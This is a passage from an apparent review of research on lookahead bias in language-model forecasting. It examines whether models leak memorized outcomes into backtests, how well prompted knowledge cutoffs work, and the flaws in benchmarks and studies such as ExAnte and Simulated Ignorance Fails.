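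Sentences about neighbouring months probably have similar embeddings, so the regression may have predicted something close to last month's value. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the model memorized the outcomes. Predicting last month's value works well for inflation and unemployment, which change slowly, and badly for GDP growth, which changes sharply. Their control tests are consistent with this explanation. Embeddings of the date alone did almost as well as embeddings of the full sentences, and shuffling the embeddings removed the effect. A comparison with a rule that repeats last month's figure would be more informative than one with a five-year average.

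Another test used software that reconstructs a text from its embedding. The software did better on sentences that paired a date with the true value of the S&P 500 than on mismatched ones, but a wider search reversed this advantage.

### From a remembered number to a forecast

A model can recall a number when asked for it, yet that memory may have no visible effect on its forecasts. In an appendix, Lopez-Lira and colleagues report giving GPT-4o the closing values of the S&P 500 for two days and asking for the next day's close. When they asked for the value outright, the model got the direction of the change right on 81% of days before the cutoff. When they asked it to "forecast" the value, its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance or than its accuracy after the cutoff. The new wording may have led the model to extrapolate from the two values in the prompt.

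In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested whether a language model's estimates for a past date draw on values from later dates. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the government's first published figure for GDP growth in a given quarter, and told it not to use data about any later quarter. They then compared its errors with the following quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and the Survey of Professional Forecasters' prediction. If the model followed the instruction, its error for one quarter should be unrelated to the next quarter's surprise.

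Crane and colleagues at first found no connection between the model's estimates and unexpected growth in the following quarter. One appeared when they controlled for the professionals' prediction and for actual growth in the quarter itself and the two before it. Between 1990 and 2024, excluding 2020, each percentage point of unexpected growth in the following quarter went with an estimate about 0.16 points higher. The figure was 0.27 for 1960–1989. The connection disappeared when they combined all the years, including 2020. They call this preliminary evidence of leakage, and "preliminary" seems right because the result depends heavily on the choice of controls and years.

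They also found two less disputable problems. One is that the model mixed different versions of GDP figures, which governments revise for years after first publishing them. When they asked for the first published figure, its answers behaved like a weighted average of about two thirds that figure and one third the revised one, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

The model was also imprecise about when figures came out. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it to name the latest month for which each of 13 economic indicators was available, and repeated each question ten times. On 20% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure was not yet out. For example, it dated the unemployment report for December 2014 to the usual first Friday of the month, but the report came out a week later. It also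 often cited old figures when newer ones were available. The model can therefore only approximately follow a prompt that says "use only what was public on this date".

When Crane and colleagues asked the same model for forecasts as of past dates, its errors were about as large as the professionals' and often a little smaller. They suggest that the model has some information from the future but remembers the past too imprecisely to make full use of it, so the two faults partly cancel. In *ChatMacro*, however, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of US inflation from ChatGPT in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date, although its simulated forecasts for past periods had matched standard benchmarks.

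### The forecast nobody can observe

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also make a formal argument that researchers cannot work out a model's honest forecast from its answers. Write θ for the weights of a model trained on all the data, and θₜ for the weights that the same training procedure would have produced from data up to date t. Given a question Q and an optional instruction P, a model scores every possible answer and returns the one with the highest score. Call that answer δ(θ, Q, P). The researcher wants to know

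δ(θₜ, Q, no instruction),

the honest forecast, but can observe only answers from the model with weights θ.

A task is future-invariant if both sets of weights give the same answer, as they should when counting the words in a document or copying out a date, and future-variant if the answers differ. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether a human analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. By that standard, forecasting is future-variant, and so are some tasks that look like simple extraction. For example, listing the risks in a document from 2007 requires a judgement about what counts as a risk, and a model may be more likely to list the ones that came true.

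The definition covers more than leaked outcomes, because later text can also improve a model's general ability. Yan and Tang's model trained on data up to 2024 averaged 54.8% on three tests of language understanding, while their 2013 model, of the same size and with the same amount of training, averaged 50.6%. A model that understands text better may give a different forecast even if its training data contains nothing about the outcome.

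Researchers often tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. They then treat its answer as a forecast made without later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the answer alone can't justify this. Suppose a model told to ignore everything after June 2024 gives Tarnholm a 66% chance of bankruptcy. A model trained only on data up to June 2024 might also have answered 66%, in which case the instruction worked, or it might have answered 30%, in which case leakage raised the forecast. The evaluator's model has the same weights and gives the same answer in both cases, so the answer can't show which case is true.

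The proof assumes only that, for every possible answer, some set of weights would produce it without any instruction. A model that receives an instruction then answers as if it had different weights, T(θ), and no instruction. A perfect instruction would make T(θ) equal to θₜ, but nothing in the set-up connects the two. The honest forecast is therefore not identified, in the statistical sense. Even when θ and T(θ) are fixed, which fixes everything the researcher can see, the honest forecast could be any answer, depending on θₜ.

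Trying many instructions does not help, because the same construction works for each one. Seeing the model's full probabilities does not help either. Bad forecasts are as ambiguous as good ones, because a model that remembers the outcome might still imitate what people believed at the time. The argument also applies to models that a developer has fine-tuned to forget.

### Why a failed recall test proves little

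If the model correctly answers a recall query about something it could not have guessed, the information must be in its weights. A wrong answer or an "I don't know" shows only that the query did not bring the information out. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that such tests give a lower bound on what a model has encoded. They are similarly cautious about anonymized documents, because a model that fails to name the company may still use what it learned about the industry.

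They illustrate the point with share prices. GPT-4o was wrong by 36% on average when asked for Apple's price at the end of a month before the cutoff. The error fell to 6% when they supplied the prices for the two previous months, and they take this as evidence that the first test had understated the model's memory. That argument is only partly convincing, because anyone who knows the last two prices can make a decent guess at the next one. The same help reduced the error from 15% to 4% after the cutoff, when the model had no prices to remember. The direction of the price change is a better test of memory, and the extra prices raised accuracy on it from 73% to 84% before the cutoff.

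A recall test gives a lower bound on what a model has encoded, but the model's forecasts may use less than that. In the S&P 500 experiment, a model forecast at chance on days whose results it could largely recite. A successful recall test therefore shows that a backtest is at risk, but the size of the error has to be measured from the forecasts.

### Assumptions that would weaken the result

The non-identification result is so strong because its proof lets θₜ be anything. In reality, θₜ would come from the same training procedure as θ and from much of the same text. Without some further assumption, a researcher cannot conclude that an instruction worked, and a critic cannot use the theorem to show that a particular forecast is contaminated.

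Detecting leakage requires fewer assumptions than recovering the forecast a model would have made without it. Sarkar and Vafa assumed only that nobody could predict very close elections. If that is true, an accuracy of 70–80% on those elections shows that later information affected the forecasts, but not what the model would have predicted for any one race without it.

Researchers could narrow the range of possible honest forecasts if they could limit how much leakage might have changed the forecast. Suppose they had good reason to think that leakage never changes the log-odds by more than 0.5. A forecast of 0.66 would then imply an honest forecast between 0.54 and 0.76. With a limit of 1.5, the range would be 0.30 to 0.90, which is too wide to be of much use. Researchers would need other evidence to set such a limit, for instance from questions where they know how much the outcome changed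 the forecast.

Another option is to assume a particular form for the leakage. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, build a statistical test on such a model. *Discussion*, a set of slides about their paper, presents it as

observed forecast = μ + L × ε,

where μ is the honest forecast, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict, and L is the strength of the model's memory. If L is 0 there is no leakage, and if L is 1 the forecast equals the outcome. Since the outcome Y is μ + ε, a little algebra gives

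μ = (observed forecast − L × Y) ÷ (1 − L).

For Tarnholm, Y is 1 and the observed forecast is 0.66. If L were 0.5, the honest forecast would be (0.66 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.32. Nobody observes L, so Gao and colleagues substitute an estimate of the probability that the prompt appeared in the training data. This estimate is a good proxy for direct memory of an article, but it may be a worse one for a changed sense of risk, which can affect forecasts about companies the model has never read about.

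Researchers can also train a model on data up to date t and use its forecast. This removes the uncertainty for that model, but applying the result to a larger commercial model requires assuming that leakage affects both similarly. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models of this kind on predicting share returns from headlines. The measured return rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when the latest instruction-tuned DatedGPT model replaced the ones trained only up to the year before each headline. If the latest model was also better at interpreting headlines, that increase is an upper estimate of what knowledge of the outcomes contributed.

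## What changes when a model is told to ignore what it knows

The easiest defence against leakage is a prompted cutoff, in which the evaluator gives a date in the prompt and tells the model to answer as if its knowledge ended then. Most tests of this method use questions whose correct answer depends on the date, and check whether the model gives the old answer instead of the current one.

### What the instruction would have to do

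*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version of this instruction. (This is a different group from Gao, Jiang and Yan, who devised the statistical test for lookahead bias.) The prompt tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year, and that it must assume it never learned anything later, even if it seems obvious.

The instruction changes the model's activations but not its weights. Suppose the model is told to ignore everything after 2018 and is asked which year Tokyo will hold the Olympics. It has to ignore both the actual year, 2021, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused the delay but isn't mentioned in the question. Then it has to give the year a well-informed person expected in 2018, which was 2020.

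To reliably ignore what it learned about events after a cutoff date, a model would need to identify when each piece of information became public. Gao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts may fail partly because some training text is undated. Knowledge of outcomes can also change which risks a model treats as important, and this is harder to set aside because there is no single fact to leave out.

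*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the language-processing conference EACL, formally requires the model to give each response with the same probability as an ideal responder who has only the facts available before the cutoff. When asked for a forecast, the model must therefore match the forecast this responder would make, as well as leave out the outcome.

### Facts, words and causes

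Gao, Zhang and colleagues built three sets of questions and tried two wordings of the instruction on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o.

The first set has 675 questions about facts that changed, such as whether people in India can use TikTok. With a cutoff before India's 2020 ban, the answer should switch from "no" to "yes". The models switched about 82.5% of the time. Another 303 questions ask for the meaning of a word that is new or has changed meaning. For example, before the video app existed, "TikTok" could only suggest the sound of a clock. The models succeeded on about 70.0% of these questions.

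In the remaining 689 questions, as in the one about the Olympics, a later event affects the answer but doesn't appear in the question. Success fell to about 19.2% on these. The models usually kept the real-world answer despite the instruction to forget the event that produced it. This result matters most for backtesting, because the later events that decide a forecasting question rarely appear in it.

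Reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, did much better on the causal questions than models that don't. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.723 and 0.701 with the two wordings, compared with 0.152 and 0.125 for DeepSeek-V3. o3 scored 0.478 and 0.533, compared with 0.144 and 0.201 for GPT-4o. The gap was small on the questions about changed facts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the causal questions depend on causal reasoning.

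A less encouraging explanation is that the model may use the outcome to work out which answer to avoid. For example, a reasoning model can write in its trace that the Games took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, add that the pandemic came after 2018, and then answer "2020", which would receive full marks.

### Restating the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept the same basic instruction and varied what the model had to write before its answer. In one version, the model restated its cutoff in a short sentence. In another, it wrote one sentence recalling relevant facts and their years. They compared these with the request to "think step by step". The table gives the success rates on the causal questions.

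| Added to the cutoff instruction | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.567 | 0.514 | 0.683 |
| Think step by step | 0.286 | 0.416 | 0.674 |
| Restate the cutoff | 0.772 | 0.655 | 0.776 |
| Recall dated facts | 0.594 | 0.529 | 0.770 |
| Restate, then recall | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.819 |

Step-by-step prompting halved GPT-4o's score. One of the paper's examples suggests that writing out the relevant facts brought up the ones the model was supposed to ignore. The question was when YouTube's Partner Program launched, with a cutoff of 2005. Under the step-by-step prompt, the model wrote that YouTube began in 2005 and launched the programme in 2007, and then answered "2007".

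This seems to contradict the good results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3. But gpt-oss-120b is also a reasoning model, and it had the highest score without any additions, and its score barely fell when it was told to think step by step. Performance probably depends on whether the model checks the facts it recalls against the cutoff, which reasoning models may do more often. Neither paper tests this directly.

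With the same instruction, GPT-4o's starting score was also much higher in the new study than in the earlier one, at 0.567 against 0.144. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. They also offered four options, where Gao, Zhang and colleagues describe two, and the scores in the table count any answer except the real-world one as a success. A model choosing at random would score 0.75 by that rule. GPT-4o still scored 0.505 under a stricter rule that accepts only the answer that fits the cutoff, so generous scoring explains little of the gap. The choice of questions and the extra options may explain more. On the changed facts, GPT-4o scored lower in the new study (0.647) than in the earlier one (0.855). The scores are useful for comparing prompts within one study, but they do not measure how often prompted cutoffs work in general.

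### GDP growth after 2010

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked it for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They then checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of 2.5%, which about half of all quarters exceed. The model was correct for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. For quarters after its real training cutoff in October 2023, it was correct 40% of the time.

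The instruction appears to have had no effect when it was only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sets before a conversation begins. When the researchers repeated it in the user's message, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 9 of the other 13. With the instruction in the user's message alone, it declined 32 times and was right on 12 of 18. These samples are too small to distinguish the model's accuracy from guessing. The 40% figure is even weaker evidence, since it is based on six quarters at most.

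The test therefore shows that a prompted cutoff can fail completely, and that a more prominent one can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But most of the change consisted of refusals, which don't provide the forecasts a backtest needs.

In a second experiment, which avoided refusals, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500 on each trading day and told it to use no knowledge from after the previous day. For days before the model's real cutoff, its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction. As with the share prices, the direction of the change is the better test. GPT-4o got it right on 69.6% of days with the instruction and 80.6% without it, while a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would be right on about half. By this measure, the instruction removed roughly a third of the advantage that memory gave.

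### ExAnte and the dates of disasters

A model can't leak an outcome it never learned, so for questions with a single answer, Liu and colleagues first asked each model without any cutoff and kept only the cases it got right. One of their four tasks asks for the exact dates of about 300 events that nobody could have predicted, such as accidents and disasters. The prompt tells the model that today is a week, a month or a year before the event. The table shows how often the model still gave the correct date, first with only the stated date and then with an added instruction not to use later information.

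| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% → 38.0% | 34.0% → 9.5% | 12.1% → 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% → 26.7% | 34.8% → 5.3% | 27.9% → 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% → 97.7% | 96.6% → 94.4% | 86.1% → 71.7% |

Explicitly telling the models not to use later information helped two of them and hardly affected the third. But when the researchers asked Gemini to check its own answer for later information and try again, its rates fell to 20.0%, 7.1% and 3.8%.

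All three models leaked more when the supposed date was close to the event. Liu and colleagues think that models rely on which things appear together in text and place them only roughly in time. This is a problem for backtesting, because evaluators often ask about events a few weeks after the supposed date.

In the stock task, the models predicted the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counted as a leak. The added instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 86.6% to 7.2%. But the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491, more than most of these shares cost at the time. Share splits may account for some of this. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20 for one in 2022, and a forecast for pre-split shares would be far higher than one for post-split shares. Whatever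 the cause, the low leakage rate does not show that GPT-4o forecast as an informed person would have.

The other tasks asked for lists. When the models had to name notable research papers published before a date, leakage stayed between 77% and 86% even with the instruction. When they had to list facts about a Wikipedia topic, leakage was between 10% and 21%, and no prompt changed it much.

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the date task on models from early 2026, using cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before each event. GPT-5.4 gave the correct date in 22% of cases on average, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%. With the cutoff one day before the event, all three did so 44–50% of the time. They also found less leakage when the prompt explicitly restricted the information than when it said "assume today is" a certain date,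 and less when the restriction came before the question than after it. These prompts all set the same limit, so a model that tracked when each fact became known would respond to them alike. By the researchers' account, such prompts condition the model but don't verify that it keeps to the limit.

### What a changed answer can hide

Most of these tests count a prompted cutoff as successful if the model stops giving the current answer, which it can do without losing any knowledge. In one example from Asai and colleagues that counts as a success, the model was given a cutoff at the end of 2020 and asked whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. It wrote that the country's legislature had voted for it on 9 June 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "no".

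The reverse also happens. When asked to define "flash mob" with a cutoff before 2003, the model said it only had information from before that year, then gave the modern definition. A model's claim to lack later knowledge is therefore poor evidence of whether its answer uses that knowledge.

A model that denies everything would also score well on several of the tests. Asai and colleagues built another benchmark of 900 historical events and asked whether each had ever occurred, with cutoffs set zero to nine years before the event. Restating the cutoff and then recalling facts raised Llama's average success from 0.720 to 0.895. But the correct answer was "no" under every cutoff, so a prompt that made the model always say "no" would have scored 1. A fairer version would include events from before the cutoff.

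The date task in *ExAnte* has the same weakness, because the only correct response is to decline. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to criticize answers that use later information, and its leakage on their version of the task fell from 76.8% to 0.8%. The model may have learned either to respect dates or to decline such questions. On the Wikipedia task, where an empty answer gets no credit, leakage fell only from 21.8% to 14.0%.

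The scoring of word meanings is lenient in another way. An answer succeeds if it is closer to the old meaning, relative to the new one, than the model's answer without a cutoff. If the model only reworded its definitions at random, about half would pass, so 70% is only about 20 points above chance.

Finally, some answer keys are wrong. One causal question asks who hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, which moved from Morocco to Equatorial Guinea during the Ebola epidemic. With a cutoff at the end of 2009, the expected answer is Morocco. But African football's governing body did not choose Morocco until January 2011, so a model that knew nothing after 2009 could only guess, while one that used the 2011 decision and ignored the later move would be marked correct.

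### From changed answers to probabilities

Leakage can improve a forecast without changing which answer the model would choose. In the Aldermere mayoral election, the market gave Rosa Lind a 40% chance and she won. Without a cutoff, the model names Lind as the winner. Suppose that under a prompted cutoff it gives her a 48% chance. It would still pick her opponent in a two-option test, so the test would miss the leakage and record a success. But the forecast's Brier score is (0.48 − 1)² = 0.27. A forecast of 0.40 made without knowing the result would have scored 0.36, so leakage has reduced the error by a quarter.

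The instruction can also push the forecast too low. If the model gives Lind 10%, perhaps because it treats the instruction as a hint to avoid the real winner, this again counts as a success on the test. The Brier score is then 0.81, and the backtest makes the model look worse than it is.

The choice of questions adds to the problem. The causal questions all concern unexpected outcomes, because otherwise there would be no change to detect. In an ordinary set of forecasting questions, many outcomes looked likely beforehand. If Lind had been the favourite at 60%, a model that successfully ignored the result would still name her. Leakage would only raise the probability given to her, say from 60% to 85%, and none of these question sets would detect that.

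Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, came closer to testing forecasts. They gave a model the current US interest rate, inflation and GDP growth, and asked it to forecast one of these figures a year ahead. Each prompt had two versions, one with the true date, such as May 2005, and one with the date changed to February 2030. Both versions gave the same figures and told the model to ignore anything it knew from after the same cutoff, three years before the true date. A model that followed this instruction should make the same forecast in both cases, because it could use only the prompt and what it knew from before the cutoff.

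The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each version at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on all three figures. The differences were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic. With the statistics for November 2008, for example, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when they were given the true date than when they were given 2030.

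This test needs no outcomes or answer key, and it detects shifts too small to change a yes-or-no answer. But a failure does not always mean that the outcome leaked. With a cutoff in November 2005 and a supposed date of November 2008, a model that drew on the first year of the crisis would break the instruction without knowing how the crisis ended. Kimi-K2 often did this openly. The models also failed when the cutoff was the forecast date itself, as in an ordinary backtest, but in that version the true date legitimately gives a model more information about the economy than the invented one does. The clearest leak was in the text of an answer from Qwen3, which cited the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting inflation as of August 2008.

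A model might also react to dates for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts across different future dates, where there was nothing to remember. The forecasts shifted, but usually by much less than they did between a true date and an invented one.

In most of these tests, a failure is strong evidence of leakage, but a pass does not show how much leakage remains in the model's probabilities. To measure that, researchers have to score the probabilities directly, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) does with Brier scores.

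## An experiment comparing instructed ignorance with real ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by Zehan Li and four co-authors, measures how much an instruction to ignore later knowledge changes a model's probabilities. (Li, Li and Cong, who tested models on Polymarket questions, are a different group.) Zehan Li's group calls forecasting under this instruction simulated ignorance. In true ignorance, the outcome was never in the training data. The group argues that if the instruction works, a model should score about as well under simulated ignorance as under true ignorance. A better score under simulated ignorance suggests that the outcomes are still affecting the forecasts.

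### Nine models and two sets of questions

The researchers took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments held between 2023 and 2025, in six domains that included business, technology and politics. They wanted every model to answer the same questions, so the pre-cutoff set has the 201 questions that resolved before the earliest cutoff of any model, April 2024. The post-cutoff set has the 276 that resolved after the latest cutoff, January 2025. The two sets total 477 questions, although the paper's description of the data gives 470.

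They classed GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models. The other six models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

Each model worked under four conditions. It gave its probability either directly or after writing out its reasoning, and it did so with and without an instruction to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. None of the questions had resolved by that date. The researchers ran each question three times per condition, averaged the probabilities, and computed

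gap = average Brier score on post-cutoff questions − average Brier score on pre-cutoff questions.

A positive gap means that the model did better on the outcomes it could have learned.

### How much of the gap remained

The instruction made the models' pre-cutoff scores worse, as it should, but closed only 48% of the gap to their post-cutoff scores. The abstract calls the remainder a "52% performance gap", and Jia (2026) repeats the phrase in *HindsightBench*. The phrase is easy to misread because 52% is the share of the original gap that remained, not the difference between the scores.

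The table gives the gaps that remained under the instruction. The last column is the average over all nine models, calculated from the two group figures.

| Answer format | Six other models | Three reasoning models | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| Written reasoning first | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.077 |

The average scores behind these gaps are less clear. A diagram at the start of the paper gives 0.11 for pre-cutoff questions without the instruction, 0.13 with it, and 0.26 for post-cutoff questions. A later table gives 0.11 and 0.24 for the two sets, but labels the 0.11 as a score with the instruction. The 0.11 is more likely the score without the instruction. If the remaining gap of 0.071 is 52% of the original gap, the original gap was about 0.14, which is close to the difference between 0.11 and 0.24. On this reading, the instruction raised the average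 pre-cutoff score from 0.11 to about 0.17. The diagram's 0.13 does not fit, because a rise from 0.11 to 0.13 would have closed only 13% of the gap to 0.26.

A gap of 0.07 on this many questions is unlikely to be due to chance. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.22, the gap between sets of 201 and 276 questions has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04.

The results by domain are much less certain. The instruction closed 91% of the gap in business and 33% in politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. The researchers suggest that elections and wars are harder for models to ignore because the news covers them so heavily. This is plausible, but if the six domains were equal in size, each would have only about 34 pre-cutoff and 46 post-cutoff questions. The margin of error on each domain's gap would be about ±0.10, as large as the difference between the two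 domains.

### What written reasoning changed

Without the instruction, written reasoning made scores worse on pre-cutoff questions and better on post-cutoff ones. The researchers infer that a model asked for only a number retrieves the outcome directly, and that writing out reasoning first disrupts this retrieval.

Less extreme forecasts would have the same two effects. Suppose a model remembers that an event happened. If written reasoning moves its forecast from 0.95 to 0.85, its Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.0225. If the model gives 0.9 to post-cutoff events that happen 60% of the time, moving those forecasts to 0.7 improves its average score from 0.33 to 0.25. Written reasoning could therefore narrow the gap just by making a model more cautious.

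With the instruction in place, written reasoning changed little, and the gap grew slightly in both groups.

The researchers then had GPT-4o check the reasoning traces from the pre-cutoff questions for logical errors and references to anything that became known after the instructed date. When the models were given the instruction, GPT-4o judged 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces and 98.2% of the other models' traces to be free of later information. It judged 99.4% and 96.7%, respectively, to be logically consistent. On a sample of 36 traces, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time on both points.

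If the audit is roughly right, open references to later events explain very little of the gap. If 2% of traces cited the outcome and scored a perfect 0, where an honest forecast would have scored 0.24, the average would fall by only 0.005. A gap of 0.07 would require nearly 30% of traces to cite the outcome and GPT-4o to miss almost all of them. So either outcomes influenced forecasts whose traces never mention them, or the two sets of questions differ in some other way.

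### Whether the later questions were harder

To compare the difficulty of the two sets, the researchers used the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. These scored 0.232 on the pre-cutoff set and 0.243 on the post-cutoff set, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, about twelve times as large, but that is probably their gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the models' gap was about six times the human one.

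Both human scores are close to 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by answering 0.5 every time. Forecasts this uninformative don't reliably show which set is easier to predict.

The comparison also does not account for the forecast horizon. People forecast each question soon after it opened, so they had recent news for both sets. A model that followed the instruction would forecast every question as of 1 January 2023. The pre-cutoff questions all resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the post-cutoff questions resolved at least two years after it. The model would probably do worse on the later questions even if it had no knowledge of any outcome, so following the instruction would not necessarily produce a gap of zero.

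This effect could be large. A well-calibrated forecaster who knows enough to answer 80% or 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.16. If a longer horizon moves those answers to 65% and 35%, the expected score is 0.23. The difference is 0.07, as large as the gap the researchers attribute to leakage.

There are two reasons to doubt that the horizon explains the whole gap. First, the models probably used news from after 1 January 2023, since a model that cannot set aside outcomes probably cannot set aside other news either. This would shorten their real horizon on the later questions. Second, the models scored about 0.17 on the pre-cutoff questions, much better than the community's 0.232, even though people could read news published after 1 January 2023. On the post-cutoff questions, the models only matched the community. Leaked outcomes explain this pattern more simply than the alternative, in which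 models with no later information beat better-informed people on the first set and lost that advantage on the second.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that distance from the cutoff matters little. In their Polymarket study, they widened the excluded period around the cutoff from 0 to 360 days, and the post-cutoff scores stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. But those forecasts were only slightly better than guessing the same probability every time, so they had little accuracy to lose.

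### The same questions for two models

A second control gives the same questions to two models with different cutoffs, which avoids the problems of difficulty and horizon. The questions resolved in the last three months of 2024. The researchers list a cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5.1, so it could not have learned the outcomes. They list DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as January 2025 here and December 2024 elsewhere, so it could have learned most of them.

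DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that postdated both models, DeepSeek did worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. DeepSeek therefore did better only on questions whose outcomes it might have known. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the gap comes from leakage, but it rests on a single pair of models.

The main text does not give the number of late-2024 questions. If there were 50, and the difference between the two models' squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error would be ±0.07, about the size of the result. The source of these questions is also unclear. The pre-cutoff and post-cutoff sets account for all 477 questions, but by the paper's own rule the late-2024 questions belong to neither set.

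DeepSeek's cutoff is a more serious problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, notes that DeepSeek's technical reports give no official cutoff, and infers October 2024 or earlier for V3.2. This experiment used V3.2-Exp, which builds on V3.1-Terminus (Willison, 2025). *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from models' behaviour, found that an earlier V3.1 model's knowledge ended in July 2024.

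*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used dated facts about the US economy to measure where several models' knowledge ends. For both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, it ended in the third quarter of 2024. If the same is true of news events and of GPT-5.1, then neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor GPT-5.1 had learned the outcomes from late 2024, and leakage would not explain the difference between their scores.

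These estimates are inconclusive. According to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026), V3.2 gained a new attention mechanism through continued training, which may have included more recent text. Qian and colleagues define the end of a model's knowledge as the quarter after which its accuracy falls below a threshold, so a model may still remember some prominent events from the following months.

Doubts about cutoffs affect the main experiment less, because most of its questions resolved well before or after the disputed dates. Jia estimated cutoffs by asking models for market outcomes month by month. Both Gemini 2.5 models recalled outcomes only up to seven to eight months before their stated cutoff of January 2025, but that still covers almost all of the pre-cutoff set. The two gpt-oss models are an exception. *LLMLagBench* found that their knowledge ended in July and September 2023, so some of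 the "pre-cutoff" questions may have resolved after that, which would make their gaps too small.

A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said it knew of no such meeting, but it gave the correct date, 15 November, when a system prompt told it that its cutoff was November. It could have guessed, because in October the press was already discussing a visit. If models did know some post-cutoff outcomes, that too would make the measured gap smaller than the true effect of leakage.

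### Jumps in error at the cutoff

If leakage causes the gap, each model's scores should worsen around its own cutoff, whereas harder questions should worsen all models' scores at the same time. The researchers plotted quarterly scores for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 when both were given the instruction and reasoned in writing. GPT-5.1's Brier score, where higher is worse, rose by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 at January 2025. The difference in timing supports leakage and is also some evidence that DeepSeek did know about events in late 2024.

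Some of DeepSeek's jump may come from one unusually bad quarter, though. If the jump started from the model's score of 0.136 on the late-2024 questions, the next quarter's score would be about 0.31. That is worse than answering 0.5 every time, and much worse than the model's post-cutoff average of 0.23.

Other studies have found less abrupt changes. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested models on about 31,500 questions generated from news articles published between 2020 and 2024, without telling the models to ignore later information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was April 2024, answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly for 2022, 69% for 2023 and 62% for 2024. For several models, the decline began before the cutoff and became steeper after it.

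Part of the smoothness comes from the five-month moving averages that Dai and colleagues plotted, which would blur a sudden jump. But they also found that most models became less accurate on newer questions even when the prompt included the article containing the answer, and missing outcomes cannot explain that decline. A fall in accuracy over time therefore does not by itself show that a model remembers the earlier outcomes.

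Li and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff. Without any instruction, their four Claude models scored 0.196–0.220 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.183–0.192 on those from after it. Lower scores are better, so the models did slightly worse on outcomes they could have learned. The later questions seem to have been easier, since two Qwen models, for which the study treats both periods as post-cutoff, also improved by 0.02–0.03 between them. After allowing for this difference in difficulty, the Claude models gained almost nothing from training on text from the earlier period.

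This contrasts sharply with the pre-cutoff score of about 0.11 in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The difference in questions is probably the main reason. Li and colleagues sampled from more than 600,000 resolved markets, many of which may hardly appear in the training text. Metaculus tournament questions are more likely to be about events that newspapers report at length.

The Polymarket scores may also hide a small leak. A Brier score has three parts:

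Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes are split. For Claude Opus, resolution was 0.048 before the cutoff and 0.034 after it, as one would expect if the model remembered some outcomes. Its calibration error was also higher before the cutoff, at 0.023 against 0.012, which cancelled most of the gain in resolution. The confidence intervals for the two resolution figures overlap, so the difference is only weak evidence that the model remembered outcomes.

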